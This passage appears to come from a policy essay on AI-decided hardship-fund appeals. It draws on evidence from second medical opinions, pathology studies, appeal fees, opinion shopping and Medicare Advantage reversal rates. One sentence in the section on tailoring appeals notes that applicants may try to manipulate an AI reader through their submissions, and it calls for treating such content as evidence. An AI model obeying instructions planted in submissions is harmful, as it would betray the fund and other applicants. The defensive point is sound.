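Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. With peer review, inspectors detected and scored 17% to 19% more violations, and the variation between them appeared to fall. Because inspectors were assigned to peer review at random, the increase is hard to attribute to anything else, but Ho is more cautious about the reduced variation. King County later made peer review standard practice.

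The inspectors' decisions became more alike, but also stricter overall. Something similar may have happened at Social Security, where the average judge's award rate fell from 70% in 2008 to 55% in 2015, although many other things changed in those years. A fund that used peer review to make its instances more consistent would need to watch its overall grant rate as well as the gap between instances.

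King County later tried to deal with the remaining differences in its restaurant grades. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* describes combining several inspections and adjusting the scores within each inspector's area, so that a restaurant's grade depends less on having a strict inspector. A fund could likewise have each instance approve the strongest half of the files it receives. With random assignment, the gap between strict and lenient instances would close without appeals, but they might still rank the care worker's file differently, so she could win with one and lose with the other.

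### What an AI appeal could copy

On this evidence, review narrowed differences among judges where someone checked decisions that nobody had appealed and the original decision-makers learned from the results. Clear rules probably helped. Relying on the losing side to appeal did not work well in the immigration courts.

An AI appeal could easily avoid part of the immigration problem if the fund offered every refused applicant the same short form, in any language, with no fee and no need for a lawyer. This might affect who wins as well as who appeals. GAO found that disability claimants with a representative had nearly three times the odds of success, though representatives may also choose stronger cases.

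Stopping the first instance from influencing the appeal is harder. Suppose the care worker forgets to attach a bank statement. A lenient instance might ask her for it, while a strict one refuses at once because she has not proved hardship. If a strict instance handled the case first, the reviewer would receive a thinner file, much as the Board receives fewer cases from impatient judges. The fund could prevent this by having a separate process collect the evidence under one set of rules before any value profile is applied.

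Random-sample review would also be much easier with AI. Two immigration judges don't normally decide the same case, so Hausman had to infer each judge's harshness from averages over many different people. The fund can give the same file to both profiles and compare the answers. If it did this for every tenth decision, including the grants, it would soon have a good estimate of how much its instances differ.

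The sample alone would do little to narrow the gap. Suppose a lenient instance reviewed a random tenth of the strict refusals, a strict one reviewed a tenth of the lenient refusals, and their decisions were final. The gap would fall from 40 points to 36, the same as with 10% take-up. Most of the benefit would have to come from what the fund did with the results.

A judge may grant more claims after a reversal, out of pride or to avoid having the case come back, but a reversal doesn't change how an AI instance running on a locked model decides later cases unless the operator changes its instructions or retrains it. The operator can change every instance at once, which no training course could do for 1,500 judges, but a bad correction would spread just as quickly.

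Some corrections would be uncontroversial. If the sample shows instances counting transfers between an applicant's own accounts as earnings, the fund can tell them all to stop, and both the strict and lenient profiles will make better decisions. But if the strict profile refuses people with £700 in savings and the lenient one pays them, there may be no mistake to correct. The fund could make decisions more consistent by bringing the profiles' readings of "reasonably" closer together, but it would give up some of the variety it had chosen. Social Security and King County didn't face this choice, because their judges and inspectors were all supposed to apply the same standard.

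## What second medical opinions have done to disagreement among doctors

Doctors also reach different conclusions about the same case, and patients can often ask for a second opinion. Many studies have measured the results, but they often don't separate whether doctors agree from whether they are right. A second doctor who disagrees with the first isn't necessarily more accurate, and doctors can come to agree more often without their accuracy improving.

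### How often the second doctor disagrees

*Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of patients who sought a second opinion themselves. The second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. Depending on the study, between 11% and 56% of patients had both their diagnosis and treatment changed. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviewed 60 cancer publications and found rates of disagreement from 5% to 69%.

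Some of this spread comes from what the studies count. According to Greenfield and colleagues' abstract, disagreements could have a major effect on patients in up to 58% of cases. That figure comes from a study of 188 lung cancer patients, in which 53 of the 91 disagreements were potentially that serious. As a share of all 188 patients, it is about 28%.

A bigger problem is that people who seek second opinions are not typical patients. Suppose two doctors would disagree about 10 patients in every 100. If those 10 sense something is wrong and ask for a second opinion, along with 10 others who only want reassurance, the second doctor will disagree in half the cases she sees, which is five times the rate among all patients.

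*Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) covers 173 patients at a Dutch hospital clinic, 85% of whom arrived without a diagnosis. The clinic gave 13% of all patients a new diagnosis, but most of them had no earlier diagnosis to overturn. Of the 26 patients who arrived with a diagnosis, only two left with a different one.

How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis also depends on who requests it. In an American study of 684 men with prostate cancer, cited by Jahanzeb, the diagnosis changed in 41.4% of reviews requested by urologists and 25.0% of those requested by patients. In most studies, patients with more education and higher incomes seek second opinions more often, just as owners of expensive homes in Cook County were more likely to appeal their tax assessments. A hardship fund would therefore learn little about how often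 its instances disagree across the whole caseload by counting successful appeals.

Doctors giving second opinions may also hide or soften their disagreement. Dutch cancer specialists told interviewers that they avoided mentioning minor differences to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which orthopaedic surgeons recommended an intervention more often if they knew that the first doctor had done so. In the paper's own study, specialists who worked from records without meeting the patients did not confirm 64.8% of the original recommendations, most of which concerned knees, backs, hips and shoulders.

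### Whether a changed opinion is a better one

A 64.8% rate of disagreement could mean that either the first doctors or the second doctors recommended a lot of bad treatment. Patients who followed the German service's advice were no more satisfied with the results than those who didn't. This is weak evidence about which doctors were right, because patients chose their own treatment and satisfaction is a poor measure of medical success.

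In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish second opinions that improved a treatment plan from those that only changed it. They examined 120 patients who had brought a treatment plan from elsewhere to Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large cancer centre in New York. Reviewers judged that the second opinion would improve the expected outcome for 42 patients and worsen it for two, one of whom bled from a tumour while waiting for treatment. Half of the 42 needed less surgery than originally planned, or none.

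However, the reviewers worked at the centre whose advice they were comparing with that of outsiders. They also estimated what would happen to a typical patient instead of checking what happened to the real ones. The researchers acknowledged the risk of bias and said they were not trying to establish firm rates. At the Dutch clinic, patients did report how they felt, and 28% said their main complaint had improved or gone away. But there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have recovered anyway.

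Published guidelines provide a firmer standard. Jahanzeb describes a German study in which 34.8% of first consultations for breast and gynaecological cancers did not follow them. A second doctor who changes a plan from one of these consultations to follow the guidelines is correcting what the profession itself counts as an error, which is what an error-only review is meant to do.

### Three pathologists and a mole

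The most useful evidence on accuracy comes from pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, because many of them can examine the same slide. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) used readings by 187 pathologists of 240 skin samples, ranging from harmless moles to thick melanomas. Each pathologist assigned each of 48 slides to one of five classes of severity. Three experienced pathologists had agreed on a reference answer for every slide.

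Nobody in the study actually consulted a colleague. The researchers simulated second opinions by combining readings that the pathologists had made separately:

1. If the first two pathologists chose the same class, that was the final diagnosis.
2. If they disagreed, a third pathologist's reading came in, and the class that two of the three had chosen became final.
3. If all three chose different classes, the middle one became final.

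They repeated this for every possible ordered trio of pathologists who had read the same slide, about 11.6 million combinations. With a single reading, 47.9% of diagnoses were wrong, compared with 44.8% when every slide got a second opinion. The sample contained unusually many difficult cases, so these rates are much higher than patients would face in practice.

The small improvement came entirely from a drop in *overinterpretation* (a diagnosis more severe than the reference), which fell from 6.3% to 3.1%. *Underinterpretation* (a diagnosis milder than the reference) barely changed, going from 41.6% to 41.7%.

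This happened because pathologists tended to underinterpret the same slides. Under the study's rule, the final diagnosis is too mild whenever at least two of the three readings are too mild. Like the majority votes described earlier, this rule favours the more common answer, so a second opinion helps on slides most pathologists get right and hurts on slides most get wrong. With second opinions, underinterpretation fell from 27.9% to 26.0% for thick melanomas but rose from 62.8% to 65.8% for moderately abnormal moles.

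If all the slides of thick melanomas had been equally hard, the rule would have cut underinterpretation from 27.9% to about 19%. It fell only to 26.0%, so the doctors' mistakes must have been concentrated on the same slides. Language models also make many of the same mistakes as each other, so a fund that adds more instances of one model should expect similarly small gains in factual accuracy.

"Mistake" may be too strong a word for some of these readings. Piepkorn and colleagues explain that the features pathologists look for, such as a mole's size and symmetry, vary continuously, with no objective point at which a mole becomes severely abnormal, so each pathologist has to decide where to draw the line. The three experts who set the reference answers, all of whom co-wrote the paper, may have drawn it lower than most other pathologists. If so, many of the disagreements resemble the one over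 the care worker's £700.

### Which cases to review, and who should review them

Laboratories often require a second opinion only when the first diagnosis is serious. Piepkorn and colleagues tested this policy and several others on the same readings.

| Slides that get a second opinion | Too severe | Too mild | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| All | 3.1% | 41.7% | 44.8% |
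| Only those first diagnosed as melanoma, including its earliest stage | 3.7% | 44.8% | 48.5% |
| Only those on which the first pathologist wanted one | 4.3% | 41.2% | 45.5% |

Reviewing only melanoma diagnoses works much like a one-sided appeal. Most of the possible changes were to a milder diagnosis, so the policy removed some false alarms but missed serious disease more often, and overall accuracy did not improve. This fits the trade-off in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

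Letting the first pathologist decide when to get a second opinion worked better. Pathologists wanted one on 43.4% of their readings, and reviewing only those achieved about three quarters of the improvement from reviewing everything. A fund could have its first instance flag difficult files. It would have to check whether the flags were reliable, since a model that confidently misreads a £2,400 transfer as earnings is unlikely to flag the file.

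The reviewers' specialty mattered more than the number of readings. General pathologists working alone got 52.8% of slides wrong, and second and third readings by other general pathologists reduced this only to 50.1%. When specialists in skin pathology gave the second and third readings, the rate fell to 40.7%, and underinterpretation finally fell, from 46.7% to 37.4%. But specialists working alone got 40.5% wrong, so adding two specialists to a general pathologist was no better than sending the slide to one specialist.

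Second opinions were more successful in an earlier breast biopsy study by some of the same researchers. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) applied the same method to 115 pathologists' readings of 240 biopsies. In one strategy, every case got a second opinion. In eight others, only some cases did, depending on the first diagnosis, whether the first pathologist found the case difficult or borderline, or whether the pathologist wanted a review or laboratory policy required one. The last three varied the pathologists' experience.

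Reviewing every biopsy reduced the error rate from 24.7% to 18.1%. Overinterpretation fell from 9.9% to 6.0%, and underinterpretation from 14.8% to 12.1%. The error rate was lowest, at 14.3%, when all the pathologists handled at least ten breast cases a week, compared with 21.5% when such pathologists worked alone. Reviewing only diagnoses of invasive cancer, the most common policy in American laboratories, made no statistically significant difference, because pathologists already agreed on most of those cases.

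Second opinions probably helped more with breast biopsies because most pathologists read most of them correctly, and because their errors were more evenly split between too severe and too mild. When one reader errs in each direction, the middle reading can still be correct. Cases with *atypia*, abnormal cells that are not cancer, were the hardest. Single readings of these were wrong 52.2% of the time, and no strategy brought the rate below 34%.

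A second reader can sometimes correct a mistake that most readers make. In a Chinese study of laboratory tests for breast cancer, *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection of ER, PR*, second opinions raised agreement with the reference scores from 80.9% to 90.9%. On one test sample, the error rate fell from 83% to 46%. A majority vote among similar readers would have raised the error rate on that sample, so the second readers must have differed from the first in a way that helped, perhaps in skill.

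### Whether doctors end up closer together

Second opinions made pathologists agree more, even where they barely improved accuracy. Two pathologists reading the same skin slide chose the same class 54.8% of the time, while two final diagnoses that each included second opinions matched 64.3% of the time. The share of correct diagnoses rose by only 3.1 percentage points. For breast biopsies, agreement rose from 70.4% to 79.3%, and accuracy rose by 6.6 points.

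The rule makes diagnoses more alike even when the common answer is wrong, so a fund that measured only how often its instances agreed could mistake agreement for better judgement.

The skin study also allows a rough estimate of something close to the gap between first deciders. Before any review, general pathologists made errors on 52.8% of slides and specialists on 40.5%, a difference of 12.3 percentage points. With specialists giving the second and third readings in both groups, the difference shrank to 4 points (40.7% against 36.7%), though this result is fairly uncertain statistically. Review removed about two thirds of the disadvantage of starting with a general pathologist.

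That is a much better result than appeals achieved in the immigration courts, but specialists reviewed every slide in the study, whereas immigrants with harsh judges often didn't appeal. The same kind of specialist reviewed both groups, and the first pathologist's reading counted only when the two specialists disagreed. A fund could narrow its gap by having two instances with the same profile review every decision, but this would have the drawback of a fixed appeal profile described earlier.

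All of these readings were independent, but real reviewers often know the first doctor's conclusion. About half of the breast pathologists said they usually hide their diagnosis from the colleague they consult. For the rest, a second opinion might produce even more agreement and less correction than in the simulations.

### When the first doctor expects a second opinion

Review can also change what the first doctor decides. The best evidence comes from a trial in Latin America, where caesarean rates were high. Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (*Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, 2004) randomly assigned 36 hospitals in five countries either to continue as usual or to require a second opinion before every non-emergency caesarean. Thirty-four hospitals completed the trial, with 149,276 deliveries.

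Under the policy, a doctor who planned a caesarean had to consult a colleague of equal or higher rank. The two discussed the case using written guidelines, and the first doctor then made the final decision. The researchers compared the six months before the policy with the six months after it.

The caesarean rate fell by 7.3% relative to the hospitals without the second-opinion policy, while the researchers had hoped to cut it by a quarter. *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section* (Chapman, Nagle and colleagues, 2019) reports a mean difference of −1.9 percentage points in how the rates changed (95% confidence interval −3.8 to −0.1). The reduction came from caesareans decided on during labour. Deaths and admissions to intensive care did not differ measurably between the groups, which suggests that most of the avoided operations were unnecessary,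 though such events are too rare for the trial to rule out a small harm.

Few of the avoided caesareans can have come from consultations that changed the first doctor's decision. According to London's summary of the trial, *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections*, the second doctor agreed with the first 96% of the time, and the consultation changed the decision in only 2% of cases. About 26% of deliveries at these hospitals had been caesareans, so cancelling 2% of those would lower the rate by roughly half a percentage point, about a quarter of the measured effect.

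The rest may have come from doctors proposing fewer caesareans because they knew they would have to justify them to a colleague. Doctors may also have let labour continue to avoid the trouble of finding someone to consult, or they may have learned from the guidelines that were part of the policy. The trial cannot separate these explanations. The rest could also be due to chance, because a true effect of half a point, small enough for reversals alone to explain, lies well within the confidence interval.

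*DECIDE*, a trial in Burkina Faso, shows that doctors can change their decisions without anyone overruling them. Researchers gave staff at some of its 22 hospitals training, feedback on their past caesareans and text-message reminders. The share of caesareans that were unnecessary fell from 19.0% to 6.6% at these hospitals and rose from 18.3% to 23.3% at the others. This looks far more effective than a mandatory second opinion, but the trials of the two approaches measured different outcomes in different countries, and the separate effects of training, feedback and reminders are unknown.

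The evidence for mandatory second opinions remains thin. Chapman and colleagues searched for trials published up to the end of 2017 and included only the Latin American one. *Mandatory second opinion to reduce caesarean section rate among low-risk pregnant women* reports that the World Health Organization nevertheless recommends the practice. The Latin American trial's main result was a change in hospitals' overall caesarean rates, which could fall even if the gap between doctors who often perform caesareans and their colleagues did not narrow.

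An AI instance has no colleague to face and no consultation to arrange, so most of these pressures would not affect it. The fund could still instruct it that another instance will review every refusal. This might lead it to check the evidence more carefully, or to refuse doubtful applications more freely, as human caseworkers may do. Running the same old files with and without that instruction would show which, if either, happens. The officials who write the profiles may also feel free to make the strict one harsher if they know a lenient instance will hear appeals, which would hurt applicants who don't appeal.

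### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A diagnosis often has a correct answer, at least in principle, even if doctors can't always find it. Ploug and Holm's argument for a right to an AI second opinion depends on there being such an answer. Elmore and colleagues point out that they could not check a breast diagnosis by waiting to see how the disease developed, because removing the tissue and treating the patient changes its course, so they relied on experts instead. Those experts were still estimating something about the tissue, and a better test might one day prove them wrong, whereas no such test could settle the care worker's case.

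Treatment choices are closer to her case, because they involve values as well as facts. For four of the lung cancer patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the second opinion meant more short-term suffering in exchange for a better chance of survival. Two doctors could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether that trade-off was worthwhile. The decision is left to the patient, who can reject either doctor's advice.

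Only about 60% of the patients who answered the German service's follow-up chose the treatment recommended in the second opinion, and about 40% had consulted a further doctor. A second medical opinion gives patients more information, but they make the decision themselves. The fund's reviewer decides for the care worker, who has to accept a second refusal unless the fund allows another appeal.

Letting the applicant choose between the two answers, as a patient can, would bring back the rule of paying whenever either instance would pay. She would nearly always choose the grant because other people pay for it, whereas a patient has reason to hesitate because she bears the risks of both surgery and waiting.

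## How applicants and institutions could game the appeal

If refused applicants lose nothing by appealing, they have good reason to do so whether or not the refusal was sound. The institution faces temptations too, because it decides how strict to make the first decision and who will review it.

### Using a fee to sort appeals

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that an appeals system can use losing parties' self-interest to find courts' mistakes. People who lose a case often know whether the court was wrong. If only those with a real grievance appeal, a higher court can correct errors without re-examining every case, which may cost less than making every trial more accurate.

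A fee can keep the others away. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”* (1996) gives the condition. Let *R*_c be what an appeal is worth to someone whose decision contained an error, *R*_n what it is worth to someone whose decision did not, and *c* the private cost of appealing. A fee *f* separates the two groups if

*R*_c > *c* + *f* > *R*_n.

Suppose a reviewer who looks only for mistakes reverses 80% of mistaken refusals and 5% of sound ones. With £900 at stake, an appeal is worth £720 on average to someone the fund refused by mistake and £45 to someone it refused correctly. If filling in the form takes £20 worth of effort, a £30 fee brings the total cost to £50, so only the first group can expect to gain by appealing.

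Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process”*, objected that this success would undermine itself. If only people with real grievances appeal, a sensible judge will allow every appeal without reading it. Everyone who loses will then appeal, and the fee will no longer screen out weak cases. Shavell answered that procedure forbids judges to reason this way, though Schwartz thought they would have an incentive to ignore that rule. A fund that uses AI could avoid the problem by not telling the reviewing instance that the file is an appeal. But this works only if the reviewer decides the application afresh, since a reviewer that only checks for errors normally has to see the refusal.

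Different value profiles cause a more serious problem. The fee works when a mistaken refusal is much easier to overturn than a sound one. Suppose the fund draws reviewers at random, half of them lenient, and lets them decide afresh. A strict instance refuses a man without making any mistake, but a lenient one would pay him. He has a 50% chance of winning, so an appeal is worth £450 to him. The strict instance also refuses a woman because it misread a transfer between her accounts as earnings. Both profiles would pay her if they read the file correctly, but a reviewer running on the same model might notice the error only one time in five, so her appeal would be worth £180. Any fee high enough to deter the man would also deter the woman.

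The fund may be happy to hear his appeal, since that is the purpose of having different profiles. But then it has little reason to charge a fee.

A fee also screens applicants by wealth. Someone with £50 to spare may gamble it on a small chance of £900, while someone with an empty account can't pay even if their appeal is very likely to succeed. In a hardship fund, the people who can't pay often have the strongest claims. Refunding the fee to winners helps only those who can afford it upfront. Deducting it from the award doesn't deter weak appeals, because losers pay nothing.

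In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) reports that about three quarters of court appeals in the United States fail. He notes that people who appeal don't pay the court's costs or the other side's, which encourages too many appeals. He also sees substantial obstacles to correcting this with fees, partly because the authorities lack the information to set them well.

The scheme also assumes that people know their chances on appeal. *The Economics of Appeals* stresses that litigants' beliefs about their chances drive their decisions to appeal. A fund's applicants may not know which profile refused them or how another would decide, and some won't know they can appeal.

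### Appealing until someone says yes

An applicant who can appeal as often as she likes can keep appealing until an instance of the AI reverses the refusal. As calculated earlier, this doesn't take long on a contested file. Unlimited appeals most benefit applicants who have time, confidence, or software that files the forms for them.

Even if the fund allows only one appeal, an applicant could submit the same request as a new application. She might not need a different profile, because rewording alone sometimes changes a model's answer, as the experiment with consumer complaints showed. The fund could prevent this by linking applications from the same person for the same expense and sending them to the same instance unless the facts have changed. The hiring vendor described earlier prevented repeated attempts in a similar way by reusing game results, but this also left applicants stuck with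 a bad result.

A strict limit on appeals can also shut out valid cases. The Los Angeles Times article *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes Amy Smith, who had a rare bile duct cancer and saw a liver transplant as her only chance of a cure. Her insurer refused the transplant several times before approving it, so a rule of one appeal might have ended her case. An exception for new evidence would help if the fund required a new document or a change in circumstances, since anyone can produce a new argument.

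### Choosing the assessor

Applicants who can choose the reviewing profile will tend to pick a generous one, much as companies can look for an auditor who will give them a better opinion. Companies most want to avoid a *going-concern opinion*, a warning that they may not survive.

Researchers can't see what opinion another auditor would have given, so they estimate the opinion each company would have received if it had switched auditors and if it had stayed, then check whether companies tend to take the better option. Lennox introduced this method in 2000, and *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* used it to find that distressed companies do shop successfully. Auditors also missed more failures among the companies that shopped, mainly among those that switched auditors for a better opinion.

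Chen, Peng and colleagues found in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* that companies in China got better audit opinions without changing firms, by influencing which partner handled their audit. This is the closest parallel to asking for another profile on the same model.

But shopping can also correct for an assessor who is too harsh. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) found that American companies avoided going-concern opinions by moving to another office of their audit firm. The companies that succeeded tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, and they chose offices that gave few false warnings. The study concludes that these switches were not opportunistic. Researchers can tell the difference because they can see which companies later fail, but a fund would see only that people who chose the lenient profile got more grants.

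Bond issuers can collect provisional ratings from several credit-rating agencies and publish only the best. This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of one grade, the highest of their ratings will be about 0.85 of a grade too high on average.

Random assignment prevents applicants from choosing their reviewer only if they can't withdraw an appeal and get a different reviewer. It also sends some people to a second strict reviewer.

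### Writing for a known reader

An applicant who can't choose the AI's profile can still tailor her appeal to it. If the care worker knows that a lenient instance will read her appeal, she can begin with the wages she would lose without her car. For a strict one, she can explain that she has already committed her £700 to the repair. Both statements are true, and the fund should want to know both. However, some applicants may invent facts to suit the profile. The fund can limit this by checking important claims against documents. Some applicants may also try to manipulate an AI reader through their submissions, so the system should treat everything in them as evidence and never as instructions.

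AI makes it much easier to write a persuasive appeal. Smith had nearly given up before she won with the help of Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeal letters. But one success is little evidence of how often such tools work.

Good figures on the number of AI-written appeals are hard to find, but appeals in American health insurance show no surge up to 2024. Medicare Advantage is the set of private plans that now cover more than half of people on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of its refusals in 2019, 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Any increase after 2024 may not show up in the new figures that insurers must publish for 2025, because those don't have to include the number of appeals.

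In theory, applicants should submit more weak appeals if chatbots make them easier to write. In the fee example, the £50 cost that deterred weak appeals included £20 for the applicant's effort. If a chatbot does the work, the cost falls to about £30. A weak appeal is worth £45, so everyone the fund refuses would have reason to appeal.

The fund could keep its profiles secret to make tailoring harder. But then applicants could not challenge a profile that misreads the rule, and the public could not check whether the profiles represent its views. The profiles might not stay secret either. A company that writes hundreds of appeals can see which arguments win, which would give its customers an advantage over other applicants.

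A better compromise is to publish all the profiles and draw the reviewer at random after the applicant has submitted her appeal. She would then have to include every fact that any possible reviewer might consider important. This isn't possible under opposite-profile review if the refusal reveals which profile made it, because she can work out which profile will review her appeal.

### Refusing first and waiting for complaints

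An institution can save money by making the first review strict and relying on most refused applicants not to appeal. In the earlier example, the strict profile grants 30 cases in 100 and the lenient one grants those and 40 more. If the fund sends everyone to the strict profile first and 10% of refused applicants appeal to the lenient one, seven people appeal and about four win. The fund then makes 34 grants for £30,600, when using the lenient profile alone would have cost £63,000. It can also truthfully announce that most appeals succeed. If AI tools raised the appeal rate to 50%, the fund would make 50 grants and its saving would fall from £32,400 to £18,000.

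Figures from American health insurers fit this pattern, though they don't prove intent. Insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. They at least partly reversed the refusal in 80.7% of appeals, but because few people appealed, this changed only about 9% of all refusals.

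KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that patients appealed. These figures cover fewer insurers than earlier figures and count requests differently, so they don't show that insurers became stricter or that appeals became harder to win.

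The most striking figures concern care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles them from the work of the federal health department's inspector general, who examined 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals left standing |
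|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 87% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 87% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 83% |

KFF suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to reverse a refusal when a patient does appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. But the same reviewer handles hospital and rehabilitation cases, where insurers upheld most of the refusals that were appealed. Independent review can't fully explain why insurers reversed 95% of appealed nursing-facility refusals, which may have been less justified to begin with.

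Successful appeals can also have innocent explanations. An executive at Duly Health and Care, a large Illinois medical practice, told the Los Angeles Times that about 60% of its successful appeals concerned administrative errors, such as missing records. An insurer that approves a request once the records arrive hasn't necessarily made a bad first decision. The Becker's article *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade group, complained that the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of care after hospital. Such variation is a reason to check requests, but it doesn't explain why insurers reversed nearly every nursing-facility refusal that patients appealed.

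The figures also can't show how many of the refusals that weren't appealed were wrong. If every nursing-facility refusal had been appealed, the share overturned could have been anywhere from about 17%, if none of the people who didn't appeal would have won, to about 99%, if all of them would have. The true figure is probably in between, because people with better cases are more likely to appeal.

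### Choosing reviewers who confirm

An institution could also encourage appeals but choose reviewers that rarely overturn a refusal. It could test several profiles on old refusals and adopt one that sounds lenient but confirms 95% of them. Applicants would struggle to notice, because a profile's wording is a poor guide to the decisions it produces.

There seems to be no documented case of an applicant or institution gaming an appeal to an AI, and reversal rates alone wouldn't reveal it. KFF found that, among large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2025, Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% of appealed refusals and Centene more than 90%. Kaiser's lower rate could mean that its refusals were sounder or that its reviewers were less willing to change them. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may request fewer treatments that it would refuse.

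Outside review makes it harder for an institution to rely on compliant reviewers. In Medicare Advantage, refusals upheld on appeal go automatically to an outside medical reviewer, and insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals. Outside review isn't automatic in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, or in the federal insurance marketplace, and insurers there reversed 47% and 43%. The inspector general has suggested that automatic outside review makes insurers look more carefully at appeals, but the comparison is only suggestive because the three markets serve different patients. A fund could get some of the same protection by letting an outside body choose the reviewing profile and test how often it disagrees with the first one.

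### Checking the refusals nobody appeals

Publishing reversal rates exposes some problems, especially if the figures are detailed. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of all nursing-facility requests. It refused 14% of them, while insurers refused 11% of the requests they decided themselves. When naviHealth's refusals were appealed, insurers reversed 97% of them. An average for each insurer would have hidden the contractor's record. The inspector general recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor.

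Percentages without counts can mislead. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of refusals on appeal does not have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none. A federal rule proposed in 2026 would require insurers to report the counts as well.

An institution can also lower its published reversal rate by rejecting more appeals, without making fairer first decisions. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) models an unbiased judge who strongly dislikes being reversed and ends up favouring the side with more resources, because only the loser can appeal. An AI instance has no reputation to protect, but its operator might. If the operator kept rewriting the instance's profile to reduce reversals, the instance could become generous to the kinds of people who appeal and remain strict with everyone else.

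The best protection is to apply the random-sample review described earlier to refusals that nobody appealed. With a sample of 400, the estimated share that a reviewer would overturn would normally be accurate to within about five percentage points, which is far narrower than a range from 17% to 99%. The institution should not choose the sample or the reviewer. The review should count factual mistakes separately, because only those mistakes show that the first stage is failing by its own standards.

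A regulator could use the sample to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. If it checked one refusal in 20 and charged 20 times the amount withheld for each wrongful refusal it found, the expected penalty would equal the saving. For a £900 payment, the charge would be £18,000. This would suit an insurer better than a hardship fund, which would pay the charge out of money meant for other people's grants.

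Reviewing only a sample makes sense if each review is expensive. Shavell gives an example in which a full appeal costs society $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000, so an appeal is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 40%. A $20,000 preliminary review would make some weaker cases worth considering. If a case appears to have a 25% chance of success, and the preliminary review will show that the true chance is either 10% or 90%, there is an 18.75% chance that it will show 90%. A full appeal would then have an expected net benefit of $125,000. The preliminary review is therefore worth about $23,400, slightly more than it costs.

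If a review by an AI instance costs only pennies, the same reasoning favours checking every refusal for factual mistakes free of charge, preferably with a different model. Applicants would still need a right to appeal, because they know things that the file doesn't show. For example, a reviewer can't tell from the care worker's old bank statement whether she has spent her £700 since she applied.

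## Whether review by another AI satisfies people and the law

A refused applicant might not accept an AI's answer to her appeal, even if the AI was accurate and nobody manipulated the process. The law may also entitle her to review by a person. Several studies have asked people what kind of review they want, but none of those described here offered an AI reviewer with different values.

### What people want from a review

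*What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) asked how people would want an algorithm's decision about them to be reviewed. In its *conjoint experiment*, participants chose between descriptions of reviews that varied at random in who carried out the review, how they did it and how long it took, so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. According to Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, the type and speed of the review mattered more to refused borrowers than who the reviewer was. An AI that answers the care worker's points today might therefore compete with an official who reads her file in six weeks.

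In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) theorize that people prefer human review because they want control over the process to improve their chances, and a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm. In an online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Interaction mattered because it let people influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, since people who like control may distrust algorithms for other reasons.

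If the care worker wants a human mainly because a human might be persuaded, she may be happier with a lenient instance that is almost certain to pay her. If she wants to be understood, leniency won't be enough. The instance would at least have to ask about her £700 and let her reply, and she might still doubt that it had understood.

Wang and colleagues ran their own conjoint experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The table shows how much each feature raised the probability that a participant would choose a system.

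| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, after the AI screens applicants or makes suggestions | 27.2 |
| A human re-reviews rejections | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human assessment from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
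| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |
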